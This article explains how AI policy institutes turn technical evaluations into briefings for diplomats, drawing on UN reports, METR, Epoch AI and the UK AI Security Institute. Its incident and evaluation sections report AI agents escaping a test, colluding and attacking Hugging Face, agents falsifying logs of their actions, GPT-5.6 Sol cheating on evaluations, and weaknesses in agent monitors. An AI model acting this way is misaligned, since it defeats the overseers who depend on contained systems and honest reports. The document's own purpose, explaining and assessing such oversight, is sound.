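# How AI policy research institutions combine technical monitoring with diplomacy

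## What these institutions do and who uses their work

AI policy research institutions study how governments should handle artificial intelligence and advise the officials who decide. Some belong to a government or a university, and many are small charities. Those that work internationally combine technical monitoring, which means measuring what AI systems can do, with diplomacy, through which states reach agreements. The two activities have separate histories. Diplomats need the measurements because the technology changes within months and few of their ministries can examine it. The people who run the tests usually do not take part in the negotiations.

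### Frontier AI and its measurement

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which few organisations can afford.

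Technical monitoring is repeated, documented measurement of AI systems and their inputs. It covers capabilities, safeguards against misuse, computing power, and incidents in which a system caused harm. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, which lets testers compare models. Evaluator access is what a developer lets an outside tester see and use, from the public product to unreleased models and internal records. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability that should trigger an agreed response.

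### Monitoring, policy research and international engagement

A small institute may do all three of these, but they are different jobs.

The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report draws on data from Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that tests models, supply many of the numbers in this field. Engineers and statisticians run such tests and have to repeat them whenever a company releases a new model. A result is reliable if another team can run the same test and get about the same score, and if the model did not memorise the answers during training.

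Policy research sets out the choices open to a government or an international body, and the drawbacks of each. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published in late August 2024, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues drew on an expert workshop held that July to consider how the world should organise scientific reports on AI. They proposed two reports: a slow, broad one at the UN, which governments would help to write, and a quick annual one on advanced AI, which independent scientists would lead. No experiment can confirm advice like this, so readers have to judge the reasoning and the precedents. The paper's 24 authors did not all agree with every point in it. A year later UN member states chose a panel of independent experts, without the deep government involvement in drafting that Pouget and colleagues had recommended.

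International engagement means working with officials from several states, either to inform them or to help them agree. The drafting of the text that set up that panel is an example of what the officials themselves do. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists an informal consultation on 17 January 2025, a first full draft on 19 March, five readings by member states, and a fourth revision on 17 July. The UN General Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 August.

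Diplomats and lawyers do this work, and they accept a sentence when no delegation objects to it. They can spend weeks on one clause. The third United Nations revision, from June, limited the resolution to non-military AI. The fourth extended that limit to the activities of the new bodies, and the adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept the change. The panel therefore cannot take up military AI, even if there is good evidence on it.

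These standards of proof can conflict. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, representatives of 195 states approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues credit this process for the strong political support the findings receive, but critics accuse the body of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. A cycle also typically takes five to seven years, by the end of which a frontier AI model would be several generations out of date.

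### Missions and tracks

Much of the audience for this work is in permanent missions. A permanent mission is a state's standing delegation to the United Nations or another international organisation, and its head is usually called the permanent representative. Missions follow instructions from their capitals, but their diplomats attend the meetings, propose wording and report on what other states will accept. Some diplomats also run negotiations. Egriselda López, El Salvador's permanent representative, co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new all-member meeting on the subject. She spoke of consultations with member states beforehand, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. A diplomatic centre is a city where many missions and international organisations are based, such as Geneva, New York, Vienna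 or Brussels.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, and the 2025 consultations on the resolution were mainly Track 1. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, who can explore ideas without committing a government. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, with the officials often attending in a personal capacity.

Some meetings between officials and outside experts serve more to orient participants than to negotiate. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises one such meeting, held over two hours on the morning of 5 February 2026 in New York. Permanent representatives and UN officials discussed the coming year with experts and people from industry, the same mix of people as in track 1.5 dialogues. Researchers also write papers for such meetings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a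 widening US-China divide* (2026) began as a background briefing for participants in a dialogue on 23 July 2026, held under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

### Why most foreign ministries cannot test a frontier model

According to the United Nations report, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Foreign ministries are probably worse placed than the average government department, since they recruit generalists and move them to a new post every few years. *Foreign Ministries and Cyber Power*, published by the London defence and security think tank RUSI, warns that states may respond inadequately to AI's effect on cyber power unless they organise and resource their foreign ministries to understand it.

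Older fields of diplomacy had decades to solve this problem. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* compares AI with nuclear security, climate and trade, where governments can call on experienced practitioners, expert networks and institutional memory. The initiative offers officials private round tables and tailored briefings, and tries to preserve knowledge when a diplomatic process passes from one government to the next. It has an obvious interest in finding that AI diplomacy lacks such resources, but the United Nations findings point to the same conclusion.

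Hiring engineers would solve only part of the problem, because they would also need access to models to test. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited in the United Nations report, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, with 59 of those models coming from US institutions, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world. Most foreign ministries therefore have no domestic frontier developer to approach. Even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures.

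### From a measurement to a negotiation and back

These institutions connect technical monitoring to diplomacy in five steps. The time horizon of AI systems, a common measure of progress, can illustrate them.

1. Measure. Testers estimate how long skilled people need for a set of tasks and then give the same tasks to an AI model. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.
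2. Interpret. Analysts work out what the numbers imply. The summary of the United Nations report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can accomplish doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, its authors add, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.
3. Explain it to officials. The panel's findings went before the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers came, by the count in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.
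4. Inform a negotiation. The UN General Assembly has told the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which Mila, the Quebec AI institute, lists for New York in May 2027, to hold consultations between governments on "common understandings" about priorities. Here a finding could affect what states agree.
5. Feed the negotiators' questions back to those who measure. Up to twice a year, the panel's co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear the views of member states.

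Some details are lost when research is summarized for policymakers. The summary of the United Nations report omits the study's name and the success rate. If the rate was the usual 50%, a system that "can accomplish" tasks of a given length also fails at them half the time, which a minister would want to know before deciding whether to rely on it.

The last step looks the weakest. The UN General Assembly tasked the panel with synthesising and analysing existing research. If answering a delegate's question requires a new test, another organisation has to choose to run it, and the resolution doesn't oblige any organisation to do so.

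### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers can act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They warn that acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting can leave societies exposed to serious harm. The United Nations report gives more weight to the risk of waiting, because evidence lags behind AI development.

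UN member states began consulting on a scientific panel in January 2025, and the panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, a lag of about 18 months. Over roughly the same period, the best FrontierMath score rose from 19% to 88%. The panel itself worked quickly by UN standards. It first met in March 2026 and wrote the report in about three months.

More testing would not remove the dilemma, because pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap". Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Evidence of harm from AI-generated media is now solid, but researchers depend on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess risks from future capabilities.

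Some evidence also supports the worry about acting too early. The United Nations report counts over 40 types of AI governance instrument already in use and finds that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured, so governments that acted first often cannot show whether doing so helped.

Capability thresholds could partly solve this problem, since states could agree on a response in advance and let the evidence determine only when to act. But developers currently define their own thresholds, with no standardised evaluation or outside verification, according to the United Nations report. An international threshold would also need a test that rival governments trust, and their trust would depend a good deal on who runs the test.

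### Five designs and four questions

Governments and researchers have tried, or proposed, five main designs for this work:

- A government testing institute is a state body that evaluates frontier AI, often under the name AI safety institute or AI security institute.
- A scientific panel is a group of experts who assess existing research for governments.
- An advisory institute, such as the Simon Institute in Geneva, studies policy questions and briefs or trains diplomats.
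- An unofficial dialogue brings together experts from different states, with or without officials, for private talks.
- A treaty monitoring body checks whether states are keeping an agreement, and for frontier AI it remains a proposal.

These institutions differ in who appoints their staff, who funds them, what access they have, and whom they answer to. The table shows the usual arrangements, though there are exceptions.

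| Design | Who appoints the staff | Who pays | What access they have | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | The government | The national budget | Models, sometimes before release, usually by agreement with developers | A minister |
| Scientific panel | Governments or an international body select or nominate the experts | Governments and foundations | Mostly published research | The body that commissioned the report |
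| Advisory institute | Its own director and board | Foundations and government grants | Public information and personal contacts | Its board and, in practice, its funders |
| Unofficial dialogue | The organisers, by invitation | Foundations, sometimes governments | Whatever participants choose to share | Nobody formally |
| Treaty monitoring body | Member states choose the head, who hires the staff | Member states, in agreed shares | Whatever the treaty grants | The member states |

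An institution's access to a model limits what it can find out about that model. Some methods for detecting whether a model is being honest require its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Outsiders can use these methods on a closed model only if the developer allows it.

The answers to the other questions affect whether a rival government will believe the result, and the formal answers can be misleading. For example, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, but those advisers gave only technical feedback. The writing team had full discretion over the content, the chair carries ultimate responsibility for it, and the UK's AI Security Institute supplied much of the secretariat.

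## How measurements of AI systems become briefings for diplomats

Neither METR nor Epoch AI has a diplomatic arm. They publish their results online, mainly for researchers, AI companies and policy specialists. Someone else, often an adviser who had no part in the test, has to turn a long technical post into a page that a delegate can use. Doing that well requires knowing how the testers got the result, what the developer let them see, and how such measurements usually go wrong.

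### Five kinds of monitoring

| Kind of monitoring | What goes in | What comes out | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | A set of tasks, a model, and software that lets the model act | A score | The public product, or the unreleased model for results before launch |
| Time horizons | Tasks that testers have timed on skilled people, and a model's attempts at them | A length of task, in hours | The same, and preferably the model's raw reasoning, which helps to reveal cheating |
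| Tracking of computing power | Company statements, chip sales, satellite images, electricity permits | Estimates for a training run or a data centre | None from the developer |
| Incident records | Press reports, company disclosures, internal logs | A count of incidents, or an account of what caused one | None for a count; logs, models and staff for a cause |
| Reviews of safety practices | Published policies, internal documents, interviews | A judgement on a developer's claims about its own safety | None to compare policies; internal documents and staff to check them |

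METR is best known for its time-horizon measurements and reviews of developers, and Epoch AI for its benchmarks and estimates of computing power. Governments have their own testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Beijing-based Concordia AI monitors frontier AI risks.

### Capability tests

A tester gives the model tasks and marks its answers. The model works through a harness, which is the software that lets it run commands and read the results. A better harness can raise the score even if the model stays the same, so an adviser who compares two scores should first check that the testers used the same harness.

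Benchmarks also stop distinguishing the best models once those models answer nearly every question correctly, and FrontierMath was already getting close to that point at 88%. Epoch AI tries to address this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI system's ability, and uses the gap between the two to predict the system's score. Epoch AI can then compare an old system with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. However, index points have no everyday meaning, so a delegate can't picture a ten-point rise as they could a mathematics exam.

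Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index that includes models it has not released. METR used these scores in a November 2026 study of the company's progress. Since October 2025 the scores had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic was using unreleased models to speed up its research, and Epoch AI could not have tested those from outside, so public scores lag behind the models the leading companies have.

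### Computing power

Analysts can estimate how much computing power went into a model without asking the developer's permission. They multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a company trains a model for 60 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed. The training run would use about 2 × 10^25 operations. If it lasted only 20 days, it would use about 7 × 10^24. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so an outsider who doesn't know how long the run lasted can't tell whether the model is above the threshold.

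Epoch AI publishes estimates like this for individual models and also tracks large data centres. It does not depend on the developers for access, so they cannot edit what it publishes. But they can withhold the missing numbers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive.

Computing power is also an imperfect guide to AI ability. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. An analyst who tracked only chips and data centres would have missed this acceleration. Compute appeals to diplomats because outsiders can partly verify it, but a treaty that limited only compute could leave much AI progress unrestricted.

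### Incident records

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on press reports and company disclosures, so they are useful for spotting new kinds of harm but poor for counting incidents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the company's best-known incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number is an allegation in a lawsuit, but if it is anywhere near right, a database built from news stories would probably have missed most of these incidents.

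The best-known incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when many of them broke out of the test and attacked the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

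Two findings matter for anyone who relies on incident records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified the record of their own actions on a small scale. The material was also far too long for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

Finding out why an incident happened takes more access than finding out what happened, and outsiders can't get that access if the company refuses. The Decoder reports that METR's list of what investigators need includes running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

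Timing can be as much of a problem as access. The first Global Dialogue ended in Geneva on 7 July, and METR dates the start of the Hugging Face incident to the same day. The investigators published their findings on 26 August, which is quick for such work, but the delegates will not all meet again until May 2027.

### Reviews of safety practices

The simplest reviews compare developers' public promises. METR, for example, regularly updates a list of the elements that companies' safety policies share. Anyone with the documents could repeat this comparison, but it cannot show whether the companies keep their promises.

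To check that, a reviewer has to see internal material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. For this pilot, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

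A review can also test one argument in detail. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report from Anthropic, drawing on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Because METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report, it published both an original and an updated review, and an adviser who cites the review has to say which one.

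These reviews fail when the reviewer has to take the company's word, as with staff interviews. In informal polls and interviews that METR drew on for its November study, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The benchmark scores had grown only 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, and both may have been reported honestly, but a delegate who heard only "12 times" would misjudge how fast the company was moving.

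### One time horizon, three answers

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on a set of software tasks:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about 2.8 hours or less. That shorter length matters more to a ministry that wants dependable work from the model.

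In June 2026, METR (2026) ran these tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness, by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours.

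No scoring rule can fully correct the data, because an attempt in which the model cheats does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The confidence interval then ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or from less than two days of full-time work to more than five years.

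Earlier tests gave more precise estimates. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A delegate could use that estimate, although the range is still wide.

The choice of scoring rule has political consequences too. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. Officials who believe a rival has moved far ahead may be less willing to accept limits on their own side.

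METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion is more useful to a diplomat than any of the numbers.

### What a delegate's note should contain

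A fair note on this test might read:

> **GPT-5.6 Sol: test results, June 2026**
>
> METR, an American nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks but could not reliably measure how long a task the model can complete, because the model often cheated. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. Some of this evidence came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve METR's text. The result does not cover other kinds of work, and newer models may perform differently.

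The adviser should leave out several tempting sentences:

- "The model can work alone for 11 hours." The hours describe how long the tasks take people. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, they do not measure how long the model runs.
- "The best estimate is somewhere in the middle." The three numbers come from three scoring rules, and averaging them would not remove the problem with the data.
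- "Independent testers found the model safe." METR focused on what the model could do, rather than on whether it would behave well, and warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust oversight.
- "The next model cheats less, so it is safer." METR was partly reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it.

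The note already deals with the question of which number is right. The delegate's next question will probably be: "Is this still true?"

### How quickly a figure ages

If the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling at a steady rate, a simple formula shows how far an old figure has fallen behind:

staleness factor = 2^(delay / doubling time)

The study that the United Nations panel cited put the doubling time at four to seven months. At four months, a six-month delay gives a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and a twelve-month delay gives 2^3, or 8. At seven months, the same delays give factors of only about 1.8 and 3.3, so the result depends heavily on a doubling time that researchers have not determined precisely.

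A figure from June 2026 will be 11 months old if a delegate uses it at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. If the trend holds, the best models available by then might have time horizons 3 to 6.7 times as long, though the tested model itself will not have improved.

This is an illustration, and an adviser should not use it to produce new numbers. Multiplying 11.3 hours by 6.7 gives about 76 hours, but METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, so nobody could use those tasks to check the result. The confidence interval around 11.3 hours already extends well past 16.

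The formula is more useful for deciding when a figure needs replacing. The factor reaches 2 after one doubling time, so an adviser who assumes a doubling time of four months could set the note to expire four months after the test. Most diplomatic processes take longer than that, so someone has to update the note during the negotiation as well as before it. Neither METR nor Epoch AI has a duty to do this for a delegation.

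### What evaluators give up for access

A company has good reasons to restrict what outside testers publish, because testers may see trade secrets or details that would help someone misuse a model. But the same restrictions can also hide unfavorable findings, and readers often cannot tell when this has happened.

A standard confidentiality agreement covered METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, and the company could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. The terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were the same. METR's account is believable, but a delegate from a country that distrusts American companies has no evidence for it beyond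 METR's own statement.

The terms of the Hugging Face investigation were somewhat better. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The company had planned for two days, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data or reported gaps in it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR could say whether the missing information was important to its conclusions. METR reported that nothing important was missing apart from what the text noted.

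OpenAI also limited the scope of the independent investigation, which did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, on the same day as theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Independent researchers could therefore tell a government what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

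Redactions were much stricter in METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

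Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since METR was studying the risk that AI development will go too fast. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the details private, as McCandlish acknowledged, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Diplomats therefore have to rely largely on METR's reputation when judging the claim that Anthropic's pace has doubled.

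Payment is easier to deal with. METR is funded by donations and does not charge the companies it evaluates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though it accepts free use of their models. That free use came to roughly $400,000 of credits in the Hugging Face investigation. Epoch AI needs less access, but it has also had financial ties. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and can see most of its problems.

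An evaluator that refuses fees is still not fully independent, because it needs the company to invite it back. METR's investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They stand by their findings but admit that this worry influenced some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. Most auditors would not have this worry, because the law requires their clients to have an audit.

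### The embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer for weeks or months, with some of the access that employees have. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. Others depend on how well the company monitors its models, which an outsider with access only to the model cannot see.

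In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let such evaluators in, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to use independent external auditors or evaluators.

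The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator that could lose a large commercial partner has an obvious reason to be lenient. A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

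According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both developers had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

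Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can still require redactions. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and much deeper access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier.

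OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's first assessors. Apollo Research published its own account of the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with Anthropic's arrangements.

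| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space, company hardware and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
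| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

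METR will start its work at OpenAI with the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment.

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved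 list. It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

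By late November 2026, Anthropic had come much closer to meeting its pledge than OpenAI had, though only with METR. Both companies still choose their own evaluators, and no law requires either company to keep them.

Diplomats will gain less from these arrangements than the companies' own boards will. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, including whatever it learns about internal-only models. Its published terms do not provide a copy for any government, so a foreign ministry will have to work from the redacted version.

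## Government testing institutes and their international network

A foreign ministry depends less on redacted reports if its own government tests the models. The UK, the United States, Singapore and several other countries have set up institutes to do this. Some of these institutes also work with foreign counterparts or help write their government's international proposals, so the same institute tests AI systems and represents a national position on them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the clearest example.

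### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it remains a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a tester may need classified information to judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon. AISI also had a diplomatic purpose from the beginning, because its founders wanted its evidence to support international governance.

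By March 2026 the AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has an office in San Francisco, near AI developers. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the October 2026 Budget gave it an additional £120 million, along with £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

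The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that AISI tests the most powerful models before their release. However, AISI is not a regulator and relies on developers to cooperate. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). AISI instead makes agreements with developers, such as a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. Such memorandums are not usually legally binding, so a company that disliked AISI's findings could probably withdraw.

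*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) says AISI is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Legal powers would secure its access to models, but companies might then volunteer less.

### From the institute to the prime minister

Findings from the AI Security Institute (AISI) have a short route to the top of government. The institute claims "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, in its job advert *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*. Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

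AISI's two directors used this route in late November 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement much closer. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

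The letter was dated 29 November. The next day Burnham cited it before a parliamentary committee and said he wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to reach an agreement on AI when Britain hosts its 2027 summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also repeated the directors' statement that they remained highly uncertain. His office had presumably prepared the proposal in advance, but he still moved much faster than the UN, which took about 18 months to go from its first consultation on a scientific panel to a preliminary report.

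AISI supplies evidence of the problem and also helps to write the British solution. Beyond its part in the letter, it will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

### A simulated network attack

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows what its tests involve. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to a full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. The model could use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt.

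Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

In May AISI reported results for a newer version, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier version had failed that test. Both versions had the same name, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the public disagreement about the model to confusion between them. Advisers who cite either result should give the version and date.

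The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of progress. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37, so two equally capable models could easily differ this much by chance. The industrial result makes real improvement more likely.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

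AISI's estimates of the trend have also changed quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Over a year, the November estimate implies 2.8-fold growth and the February estimate 5.9-fold growth. A government that based a one-year plan on the November estimate would have had to revise the plan within three months.

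### American, European and Singaporean counterparts

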